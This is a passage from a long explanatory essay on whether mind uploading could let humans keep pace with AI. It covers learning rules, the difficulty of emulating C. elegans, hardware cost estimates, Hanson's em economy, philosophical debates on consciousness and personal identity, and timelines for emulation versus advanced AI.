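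To let a model learn, researchers have to give it rules for changing its synapses. One well-known rule depends on timing. If neuron A fires *t* milliseconds before neuron B, the synapse from A to B gets stronger by

*A*ₘₐₓ × e^(−*t*/*τ*)

and if A fires *t* milliseconds after B, the synapse gets weaker by the same amount. With a maximum change, *A*ₘₐₓ, of 1 per cent and a time constant *τ* of 20 milliseconds, firing 10 milliseconds earlier strengthens the synapse by 0.6 per cent. The effect is that A gains influence over B if A tends to help make B fire.

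Real synapses change over seconds, hours and weeks through different chemical processes, and sleep, stress and drugs all affect how much people learn. Researchers know several rules for how synapses change from experiments on small pieces of tissue, but they don't know whether the same rules hold in a living animal behaving normally.

A scan of a dead brain shows the state of each synapse at one moment, but not the learning rule that governs how that state changes, and many different rules could have led to the same state. Researchers can't scan the brain again later to see what changed, because the first scan destroys it. Stains for particular proteins would give clues, since the molecules at a synapse affect how it changes, but researchers would first have to work out in living tissue what each combination of molecules does.

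Small errors in a rule could add up. If a model weakened every synapse by an extra 1 per cent a day, each would have less than 3 per cent of its original strength after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that keep synapses within a healthy range, and a good model would need them too. A model could pass every test lasting a few minutes and still drift away from the original person within months.

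Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a model that can learn, which researchers at Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University built from small standard circuits. It learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories about as well as laboratory animals did, and its progress was similarly erratic, although the researchers had not trained it on any data from animals. This is evidence that known biological principles are enough for some learning. But the researchers designed the circuits instead of copying them from an animal's brain, so the model does not show how to restart learning in a scanned brain.

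One reason for optimism is that people probably differ much more in their wiring than in their learning rules, so researchers might have to work out most of the rules only once. After that, each new upload would mainly need a scan.

### The worm objection

Sceptics of all these plans point to *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. Scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 but still have no working emulation of it, so the sceptics see no reason to expect them to emulate a person.

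Simulations of the worm remain incomplete despite years of work and sufficient computing power. The volunteer project OpenWorm started in 2011 and has produced a virtual worm that can crawl, but it doesn't reproduce most of what real worms do, such as following smells or learning. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), includes 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its developers could check only five of its neuron models against electrical recordings, and they chose the properties of the rest by grouping similar cells.

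Schons replies that the necessary recordings are missing. No one has recorded all the worm's neurons at once. The best attempts capture about half of them, and only for minutes. In one of the largest datasets, Atanas and colleagues (2023) followed about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 moving worms for 16 minutes each, taking 1.7 measurements a second. The worm is unusually hard to record because it keeps bending and its head swings sideways by nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of which neuron is which.

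One group has estimated how much more data modellers would need. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 time steps, or some 14 seconds. Each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. If a ninefold improvement is needed to get from 20 steps to 180, that takes

log 9 / log 1.57 ≈ 4.9 doublings

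or about 30 times as much data, which means recordings from some 8,400 worms. That would be a large project, but not an impossible one. It would produce a better simulation rather than an emulation, however, because these networks predict activity without using the worm's wiring.

The worm may also be a worse starting point than its size suggests. Many of its neurons send graded signals instead of firing. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, partly because the worm's neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. No worm model yet includes most of these chemicals. Zanichelli and colleagues say fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, which also helps explain the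 slow progress.

Missing recordings are a good explanation for the failure to emulate the worm so far, so that failure doesn't prove that emulation is impossible. But recordings are much harder to get in larger brains. The best methods can measure about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a full recording would need 200 measurements a second from all 70 million, which is 700 times as much data. A full human recording would need 860,000 times as much data as the best mouse recordings now provide. He does not expect recordings this detailed of any whole mammal brain in the near term.

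Supporters of emulation therefore hope to make recordings unnecessary. They plan to record neural activity in small animals, scan the same animals' brains, learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply this to scans of larger brains. The first attempt uses a larval zebrafish, which is transparent and has about 100,000 neurons. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of them for two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Such data sets have cost more than $10 million since 2019. If the plan works in fish and flies, the worm objection will be much weaker, but so far nobody has predicted the behaviour of a whole nervous system from its structure.

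A working emulation of a human brain would not necessarily be an upload of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would have a human brain's general design but not one person's memories and personality. Memories and personality depend on details that vary between individuals, even in very simple animals. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

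## How fast and how costly an emulated person would be

If researchers scanned someone's brain and ran it with working learning rules, she would exist as data and a program. *Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on emulation, describes storing the software model of a mind and later downloading it to new hardware. An uploaded tax lawyer could become 50 tax lawyers overnight if someone paid for 50 sets of hardware. Her employer could pause her between cases without her noticing, and faster computers would let her think faster. Engineers could alter her brain by editing the file, and if a change went wrong, they could restore yesterday's backup and she would lose only a day.

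A living person can't do any of this, which is why supporters expect uploads to keep pace with AI. But uploads would have limits even in principle. The 50 lawyers would start to differ as soon as they worked on different cases, and nobody knows how to merge their memories back into one brain.

### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described what a society of uploads, or "ems", might look like. Employers would copy the most productive people, so most ems would be copies of perhaps a thousand humans or fewer. Because anyone could add another copy of a good worker, competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em. The typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a human, experiencing almost three years in a day. The economy would double every month or so. Ordinary humans would be too slow to compete for jobs and would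 live off their investments.

The scenario depends on very cheap hardware. Hanson assumes that an em costs far less to run than a human costs to employ, and that, over a wide range, doubling the spending on an em doubles its speed. He also assumes that people will understand ems too poorly to redesign them, so ems remain recognisably human.

Hanson's other main assumption is that emulation arrives before AI that can do most human jobs without copying a brain. He asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, which at a constant pace implied another two to four centuries. AI has improved far faster than that since 2016, so this assumption is now the weakest part of the scenario.

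### What one upload would need

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo by LessWrong forum user djbinder, estimates in detail the hardware an emulation would need. According to djbinder, the ideas are human, but Anthropic's model Claude helped extensively with the calculations and writing, and produced most of the appendices. The hardware arithmetic is in those appendices, so it is worth checking.

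The estimate starts from a brain model in the *State of Brain Emulation Report* that divides each neuron into five compartments and updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times a second. Each update of a synapse takes about eight arithmetic operations:

170 trillion synapses × 10,000 updates a second × 8 operations ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The neurons add about 2 per cent. The H100, an Nvidia chip often used as a unit of AI computing power, can do 6.7 × 10¹³ operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic alone would need about 209,000 chips. Reading every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second would need between 400,000 and a million.

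Nearly all of that work would be wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, and between pulses the state of a synapse fades in a predictable way. A program can therefore ignore a synapse until a pulse arrives, then calculate in one step how far its state has faded. At one pulse a second, this takes about 100 operations instead of 80,000.

djbinder expects the whole simulation to need 10 to 50 times less computation, not 800 times less, because the neurons still need constant updates and pulses have to travel between chips. Storing numbers less precisely halves the requirement again, and adding learning roughly doubles it. The result is 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which 2,300 to 7,700 chips could handle.

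Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to store every synapse, including inactive ones. The memo estimates that this takes 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so that would require 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Yet the memo estimates 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central figure of 20,000, which could hold only 1.6 petabytes.

The appendix explains most of the difference. Its central case deletes the weakest synapses until the rest fit into about 2 petabytes, and its optimistic case deletes enough to reach 1 petabyte. The main text describes this pruning as something that could lower the range further, although the range already includes it. The memo also rounds down:

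| What the computer stores | Petabytes | Chips in the memo | Chips at 80 gigabytes each | Cost an hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily pruned brain | 1 | 10,000 | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| Moderately pruned brain | 2 | 20,000 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| All synapses, less precise numbers | 3.5 | 40,000 | 43,750 | $87,500 |
| All synapses, full precision | 5 | 60,000 | 62,500 | $125,000 |

The memo's headline price of $40,000 an hour is therefore for a brain that has lost about two-fifths of its synapses. djbinder acknowledges that nobody has validated pruning in detailed brain simulations. Without pruning, the price roughly doubles, which is a small change compared with the other uncertainties, but a pruned emulation may be a different person from the original.

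### Why the time step limits speed

A neuron's pulse lasts about a millisecond, so a detailed model has to advance in much shorter steps to reproduce it. The computer has to calculate these steps in order, because what a neuron does next depends on the pulses that have just reached it. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it has to finish each step in 100 microseconds to run at normal human speed, and in 100/*N* microseconds to run *N* times faster.

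If 20,000 chips share 86 billion neurons, each chip has 4.3 million, and each neuron takes about 345 operations per step. At the lower precision, a chip can do 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so updating its neurons takes

4.3 million × 345 / (1.3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 11 microseconds.

At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for exchanging pulses with other chips. At ten times, each step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons, so djbinder puts the top speed at about five times real time. More chips would help up to a point. If the emulation used the 43,750 chips needed to store an unpruned brain, each chip could update its neurons in about 5 microseconds. Ten times human speed might then be possible, at more than double the price.

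At 100 times human speed, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between two machines and back. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed and would need steps of 0.1 microseconds. In that time, a signal in optical fibre covers 20 metres, far less than the length of a building that could house tens of thousands of chips.

The limit on messages is a little less strict than djbinder assumes. Pulses take time to travel between neurons, so a chip can safely run ahead of the others by the shortest of these delays. If engineers put neighbouring neurons on the same chip, so that pulses between chips always took at least a millisecond, the chips would have to exchange messages only once every ten steps. They would still have to update the neurons at every step.

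Recent measurements suggest that communication is the main difficulty. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, on processors that keep memory next to the computing cores. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors, a record for this standard test, but at best 15.6 times faster on eight. The neurons were much simpler than those in djbinder's estimate, and the synapses didn't learn.

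A human brain has over a million times as many neurons as that patch. At the same number of synapses per processor, emulating it would take more than two million processors, and the test provides no evidence that they would stay fast. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each pulse delivered to a synapse. If all 170 trillion synapses in a human brain received one pulse a second, the emulation would use 2.2 megawatts, or about 110,000 times as much power as the brain.

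Zanichelli and colleagues also regard memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Faster arithmetic, which has driven much of AI's progress, would therefore help uploads much less than it has helped AI.

### The price of an hour's thought

If an upload cost $40,000 an hour to run and thought five times as fast as a human, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking would cost $8,000. djbinder compares this with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work. Existing AI can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. The 20,000 chips that would run one upload could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

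There would also be very few uploads. djbinder uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If those chips ran nothing else, they could run about 2,000 uploads, or around 900 without pruning.

Prices will fall. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the $8,000 would reach $200 in about 11 years. But AI would run on the same cheaper chips, so the upload would still cost more than AI even once it matched a human professional's price.

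### Simplifying a mind

A much lower estimate of the brain's computing power could change these prices. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. The approach he trusts most assumes 1 to 100 operations for each pulse that crosses a synapse. With 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ of these pulses a second, the brain's computing power would be 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

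Carlsmith also used physics to look for an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. He thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ operations a second.

Carlsmith's central figure is 14,000 times lower than the 1.4 × 10¹⁹ that djbinder starts from, but it is an estimate of the computation needed to do the brain's work by any method. An emulation has to do that work in the brain's own way and reproduce one particular brain. If Carlsmith's figure were enough for an emulation, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic for $30 an hour, which would make uploads cheaper than many professionals.

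Other estimates show a similar gap. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that matching the function of every brain region would take 10¹⁶ calculations a second, but that emulating the brain would take 10¹⁹. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) also uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit for one brain, within a published range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but cautions that this much computing power would not necessarily reproduce a human mind.

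Carlsmith also deliberately leaves out memory, the reason djbinder's upload is so expensive. Even at one byte per synapse, a brain's wiring would take up 170 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 2,125 H100s and cost about $4,250 an hour, no matter how few operations the brain needed.

To get close to $30 an hour, engineers would have to drop most of the brain's individual detail. Treating each neuron as a single point instead of a set of compartments cuts the computation needed about a hundredfold, but may lose calculations that happen in the neuron's branches. A more drastic method is to model the average activity of groups of neurons. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues for such models in research on how chemical receptors affect the whole brain, noting that a detailed model of one human hemisphere takes about six days to run on 120 processors.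 Averages may be enough to study a drug, but a memory probably depends on which neurons fire.

Engineers could also distil the emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it. This might be fairly cheap if the network can learn from each brain region separately, because every pulse inside a region would provide training data. If the network can learn only from what the emulation says and does, it gets about ten bits of data a second. djbinder guesses that engineers could distil someone's behaviour over the next few seconds at reasonable cost, but doubts that they could capture how that person's beliefs change over years.

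Recording even one year of her life at five times human speed would require running the full emulation for 73 days, at a cost of about $70 million. If the emulation is conscious, it would also have to live through that year to produce the data. The finished network would be a simulation of her, not an emulation. It might do her job very well, but an AI system that doesn't copy anyone might do it equally well.

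### Outclassed or unstable

djbinder thinks AI designed for the purpose could probably do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than an upload. Evolution had to build the brain from cells, within a tight energy budget, and much of the brain does work that abstract thinking doesn't need, such as controlling the body. A faithful emulation inherits all of this. Its main advantage would be that it is a particular human being, with her own values and experience. This could matter for a role that people will trust only to a human, but it isn't a way to match AI in general.

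Others expect an upload to change too much for this comparison to hold for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thought it might help people build safe AI. An upload could make a thousand copies of herself, change each one slightly, keep whichever did best on a set of problems, and repeat, without needing to understand why a change worked. Unlike someone taking a drug, she could also add neurons, and she could undo a mistake by restoring a backup.

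At the memo's prices, though, testing a thousand copies for one week of their own time, at five times human speed, would cost $1.3 billion and occupy 20 million chips, half the forecast world supply for 2026. One-hour tests would cost only $8 million, but they would miss personality changes that take weeks to appear. Rapid self-improvement therefore requires either uploads that are already cheap or a theory of the brain good enough to make most of the trials unnecessary.

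It is also easy to select for the wrong trait. A copy that solves more problems might care less about other people, and the test would not show it. djbinder points out that common drugs, and even single genetic variants, alter people's thinking and emotions. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far bigger change.

The two predictions are more compatible than they look. An upload whose mind stayed close to the original person's would probably fall behind AI, for the reasons djbinder gives. One who rebuilt her mind might keep up, but the more she changed, the less her success would show that humans can keep pace.

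### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Some people who worry about advanced AI think that trying to build uploads would increase the danger. They argue that researchers will learn how parts of the brain work, including how it learns so much from so little data, long before anyone can emulate a whole person. AI companies could use those discoveries at once, and they have far more money and engineers than neuroscientists. A project that got 90 per cent of the way to an upload might therefore produce much more capable AI and no upload. Filling the remaining gaps with machine learning would not solve the problem, because it would make the emulation more capable without making it more human.

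djbinder considers the effect negligible. The memo estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress and that an extra $100 million would be about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant research. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days. The memo's range is 0.2 to 4 days. Of the major advances djbinder lists, neuroscience directly inspired only two, artificial neural networks and the convolutional networks that process images, both before 1990.

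This is good evidence about ordinary neuroscience, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Nobody has yet worked out how the brain learns, so past AI progress can't show how useful that discovery would be. The high estimate allows for a 20 per cent chance per decade of a breakthrough that brings AI forward by five years, but djbinder chose both numbers by judgment. The estimate also covers only $100 million, whereas Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions. A project of that size would cost far more than is now spent on the relevant neuroscience, and it couldn't succeed without making the discoveries that critics fear.

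Research into the brain's learning rules is probably riskier than mapping its wiring, because learning rules could help anyone build a machine that learns, while a wiring map records only what one brain has learned. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that mapping brains would on balance reduce the danger from AI. But an upload also needs the learning rules in order to learn, so a project that avoids the riskier research can't produce an upload that keeps pace with AI.

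## Whether an upload would be the same person

Even if someone built an affordable upload that learned, ran fast and kept up with AI, the original person would not necessarily have kept up. If the upload was not conscious, there would be nobody in it to benefit. If it was conscious but a different person, humanity would have a descendant that kept pace, while the original person was dead or still thinking at her old speed.

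Whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person are separate questions. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would be conscious and have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

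Nobody knows why brain activity comes with experience at all, so Chalmers doesn't try to derive an upload's consciousness from a theory of the brain. He starts with someone who is already conscious and changes her brain in small steps. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and takes its place. Other devices do the same until no neurons are left. His argument runs as follows:

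1. An artificial part can respond to every input exactly as the original neuron would have.
2. The person therefore behaves just as she would have without the replacement, and goes on saying that she is conscious.
3. Along the way her consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because a single neuron, or even a piece of one, would then make the difference between full consciousness and none.
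5. It is unlikely to fade, because she might then see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset.
6. So it probably stays, and the wholly artificial brain at the end is conscious.

Chalmers concludes that consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain affect each other, not on what they are made of. On this view, an upload made from a scan would also be conscious if its parts affected each other in the same way.

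Most of the dispute is about whether consciousness could fade unnoticed. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Chalmers assumes what he sets out to prove. If consciousness depends on living tissue, the experience of the person in Chalmers's argument would change as the tissue disappeared, and she might not notice, since people often miss large changes in what they see. People with Anton syndrome, which follows damage to the visual cortex, are even more mistaken, insisting that they can see when they are blind. But they walk into furniture, and their brain damage explains the mistake. The person in Chalmers's argument crosses the room without difficulty and every part of her brain works, so it is much harder to explain how she could be so wrong.

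The philosopher John Searle described a more frightening possibility in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As chips replace a patient's visual cortex, she realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice say that she sees a red object. This doesn't fit Chalmers's case well, because it requires her to have a new thought, that she is going blind, while every part of her brain works as it did before.

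### Simulated rain and living cells

Searle's best-known objection is that simulating a process does not reproduce it. A computer model of a storm does not get anyone wet, so he saw no reason to think that a computer model of a brain would feel anything. Seth applies this objection to uploading in his 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He argues that if an upload needs an extremely detailed model of the brain, a mind is no more likely to appear in that model than a hailstorm is to appear inside a weather forecaster's computer.

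Chalmers agrees that simulated rain isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. The comparison with rain therefore can't rule out a conscious simulated brain until someone shows that consciousness is more like rain than like computing. Seth accepts that a simulated brain could be conscious if consciousness requires only the right computation, but he thinks people accept that premise far too easily.

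Seth argues in part that what a neuron does is hard to separate from what it is made of. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons may fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, diffuses through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Seth concludes that silicon can't perfectly replace a neuron. If he is right, Chalmers's argument fails because it assumes such a replacement is possible.

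This is a serious objection to replacing neurons inside a living brain. It is weaker against an upload that runs entirely on a computer, because the program could simulate nitric oxide and metabolism. The dispute then returns to whether simulating them is enough.

Seth also suggests why being alive might matter. On his account, people perceive the brain's best guesses about what causes its signals, and the brain makes these guesses above all to keep the body alive. Emotions reflect how well it is succeeding. Individual cells also keep themselves alive by constantly rebuilding themselves, which computers don't do. Experience may therefore depend on the activity of staying alive, not on any program that describes it.

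Seth says that he has no conclusive argument and that his view is a minority one. He points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But those creatures also have brains, so we can't tell from this whether consciousness depends on life or on how the brain is organised. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner considers Seth's approach indispensable to research on AI consciousness but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. If a machine could have those properties too, Seth's case would count against uploads on ordinary computers but not on every kind of hardware.

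### Two uploads from one scan

Even a conscious upload might be a new person. Many philosophers think a person survives as long as her memories, beliefs and character continue, with each mental state depending on earlier ones in the right way. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of this kind, and 17 per cent a biological one. An upload made from an accurate scan seems to meet the psychological standard.

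But engineers could load the same scan of a person, A, onto two computers, creating uploads B and C. If B and C were both A, they would have to be the same person as each other. Yet they are clearly two people, since B could learn French while C was switched off. So they cannot both be A, and because both come from the same scan and remember A's childhood, nothing could make one of them A rather than the other.

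In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson uses this case to challenge uploading in general. Making one upload involves the same process as making two, so if the process doesn't move A to a computer when it happens twice, it is hard to see how it could when it happens once. The usual answer adds a rule that A survives only if exactly one person continues her mental life. But then a technician who made C in Tokyo could end A's life in London without affecting B.

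The rule works even worse if the scan leaves the brain unharmed. The woman who leaves the clinic and the upload both continue A's mental life, so the rule implies that neither is A and that a painless scan has killed A. Olson adds that if Martians were scanning his brain right now and made an upload from the scan, under the rule he would cease to exist and nobody would notice.

Some philosophers say instead that a person survives as whoever continues her most closely. That is the woman with the original body after a non-destructive scan, but the upload if the scan destroys her brain. Her survival as the upload then depends on whether her old brain still exists. Chalmers turns this into an argument for pessimism about survival. If an upload of a man called Dave is not Dave while Dave's body is alive, it is unclear why destroying the body would make the upload Dave.

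It is also hard to say how moving a person would differ from copying him. Olson imagines that two societies have a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself a long interrogation, while the Austrian society wants to bring the real Wittgenstein back to life. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan.

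### Why Parfit thought identity mattered less

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we need not decide which copy is the original. He imagined surgeons dividing a patient's brain in two and putting each half into a new body, so that two people wake up with her memories. If only one half survived, most people would say that the patient had survived, and it would be strange if she died because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that she is not identical to either person but has the relation to each that makes survival worth caring about.

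This removes the contradiction, because Parfit never says that A is B or that A is C. On his view, A has much the same reason to care about both uploads' futures as about her own. But she has only one house and one job, and Chalmers notes that it is unclear whether an upload should have the same rights as a living original. Parfit's answer is also only partly reassuring for someone who hopes to keep pace with AI. After a non-destructive scan, what matters to her continues in a fast upload, but it also continues in the scanned woman, who thinks no faster than before.

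Defenders of branching identity go further than Parfit and say that A is the same person as both of her successors. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has published a defence of this view as it applies to someone who stays awake during a non-destructive upload. On the branching view, one stream of consciousness divides and both branches continue it equally, whereas most people assume that the original stream stays in the old brain and a new one starts in the computer.

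To avoid the contradiction, a defender has to explain how two people who differ can both be A. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the distinction between a type and its tokens. The novel *Moby-Dick* is a type, and each printed copy is a token. If a person is also a type, B and C are two copies of one person. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract in this way. Olson replies that abstract things never change, whereas people fall asleep, wake up and change their minds. If the copies do the thinking and feeling, a copy about to die has little reason to be comforted by the existence of another.

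David Lewis proposed a different solution in 1976. He thought two people had been there all along, sharing one body until they separated. This is consistent, but it means the number of people in a room today depends on how many copies of them someone makes next year.

### The body that stays behind

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies are symptoms of a deeper problem. People appear to be animals, and a material thing can't travel as information. However accurate the scan, the animal stays where it was, alive or dead. On this view, a destructive scan kills the person and creates someone else who falsely remembers being her. Olson says the result is the same if a person is a brain, because scanning doesn't move the brain either.

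Gradual replacement is much harder to dismiss, since most of the brain stays in place at every step. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If Dave is the same person after each month as he was before it, he is the same person after all 100. Anyone who denies this has to say either that replacing a tiny part of his brain kills him or that he dies gradually. But ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and hardly anyone thinks this gradually kills people. Chalmers then speeds up the process to hours, minutes and seconds, and asks why replacing the whole brain at once should be different in principle.

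In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Clas Weber answers that the speed of replacement matters for ordinary objects too. A garage that replaces a car's parts over many years returns the same car, but one that replaces them all overnight returns a new one. On his account, an object persists if its own parts mostly cause its next state, and a new part becomes one of its own only after working with the others for a while.

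In Weber's simplified model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three units of time. If *r* parts change in each unit, then after the first few units the number of old parts is

100 − 3*r*.

Changing one part at a time leaves 97 old parts, changing five at a time leaves 85, and changing ten at a time leaves 70. If all the parts change at once, none are old. Replacing all the neurons in a human brain at 1,000 a second would take about 1,000 days. If each new neuron needed a full day to become part of the brain, about 99.9 per cent of the neurons would count as old at any moment.

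The three units are illustrative rather than measured, and the model doesn't show where survival ends. Weber is responding to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene (2016), who argue that there is no plausible cut-off between slow and instant replacement, so either both preserve the person or neither does. He accepts that the boundary may be vague, like the one between a heap of sand and a few grains. Vagueness is harder to accept about one's own survival than about a heap, but it doesn't make slow and instant replacement the same.

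Assuming that uploads are conscious, the main accounts give these answers for one upload:

| Account of survival | Scan destroys the brain | Scan leaves the brain intact | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental continuity, no branching | she becomes the upload | she is neither | she survives |
| Closest continuer | she becomes the upload | she is the living person | she survives |
| Branching identity | she becomes the upload | she is both | she survives |
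| Parfit | what matters continues | what matters continues in both | what matters continues |
| Continuity of the brain (Weber) | she dies | she is the living person | she survives |
| Continuity of the animal (Olson) | she dies | she is the living person | she stays with her body |

Gradual replacement looks safest. Chalmers says he would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body, though he would hesitate before a destructive scan. But the scanning methods researchers are developing destroy the brain, and nobody has a device that could replace its neurons one by one.

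Gradual replacement would also produce only one artificial brain. To run 50 copies, restore a backup or move to a faster computer in one step, engineers would have to copy its contents, which again raises the question of whether a copy is the same person. On Weber's account, a woman who survived the replacement of her neurons could still die when someone restored yesterday's backup. To keep pace with AI safely, she would have to upgrade her hardware piece by piece. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of her mind if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before.

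### What an upload could tell us

Experiments could settle some of this. Engineers could test whether an artificial neuron can replace a real one without changing how the surrounding tissue behaves. Neuroscientists could learn which processes disappear when people lose consciousness under anaesthetic. Finding that consciousness depends closely on the pattern of signals and hardly at all on the cells' metabolism would make Chalmers's view more plausible, and the opposite finding would support Seth's. But Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, warns in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that no theory of consciousness is yet good enough to make such measurements trustworthy. Even a theory that worked for human brains might not apply to machines.

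Asking the upload wouldn't help, because an accurate emulation would say what the original person would have said, including that she was conscious and remembered her childhood. It would say this whether Chalmers, Seth or Olson was right. If it denied being conscious, engineers would have good reason to suspect a fault in the emulation. If destructive uploading does kill people, the victims couldn't report it. Two uploads from one scan would each claim to be the original with equal confidence.

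Chalmers expects gradual uploading to convince most people, because their uploaded friends and relatives would seem unchanged. He is probably right, but people's acceptance of uploads would not be evidence of what uploads experience. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) connects uploading with the social construction of identity. Courts could decide, for example, whether an upload owns the original person's house. But even if a court ruled that the upload was legally the same person, someone about to have a destructive scan would still not know whether she should expect to wake up.

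More information about the procedure might not settle whether an upload would be the same person, because philosophers also disagree about what survival requires. The 2009 survey described a teleporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Although the philosophers who answered knew what would happen to the body, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. Among supporters of the psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival, while 70 per cent of those who held the biological view chose death.

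## Which would come first: advanced AI or enhanced humans

Even someone sure she would survive uploading would need the technology to exist before AI far surpassed her. How much uploading, implants or genetic selection could help depends on when each arrives and how capable AI is by then.

### Dates for enhanced humans

Nobody has a credible date for when implants will make healthy people think better. Companies are still testing brain implants on patients. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil predicts that microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, but no one has built such robots.

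Embryo selection has a more predictable timetable. A child conceived this way now will turn 20 in 2047, probably with an IQ a few points higher than if her parents had picked an embryo at random. If she becomes a scientist, she will need several more years of training. Laboratory-made eggs might bring larger gains, but these are further off because the 20 years start only when the first such child is born.

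For emulation, Schons expects an accurate model of a very small brain, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s. But he says the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which at the latest would be close to the end of the century. These dates are for a generic brain, so uploads of particular people would come later.

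Other neuroscientists are less optimistic. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 of them in *What Are Memories Made Of?* The median estimates for a working emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons has studied the question more closely than most of those surveyed, but people who devote themselves to a technology tend to expect it sooner.

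### Dates for advanced AI

Forecasts for AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a system good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved director Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

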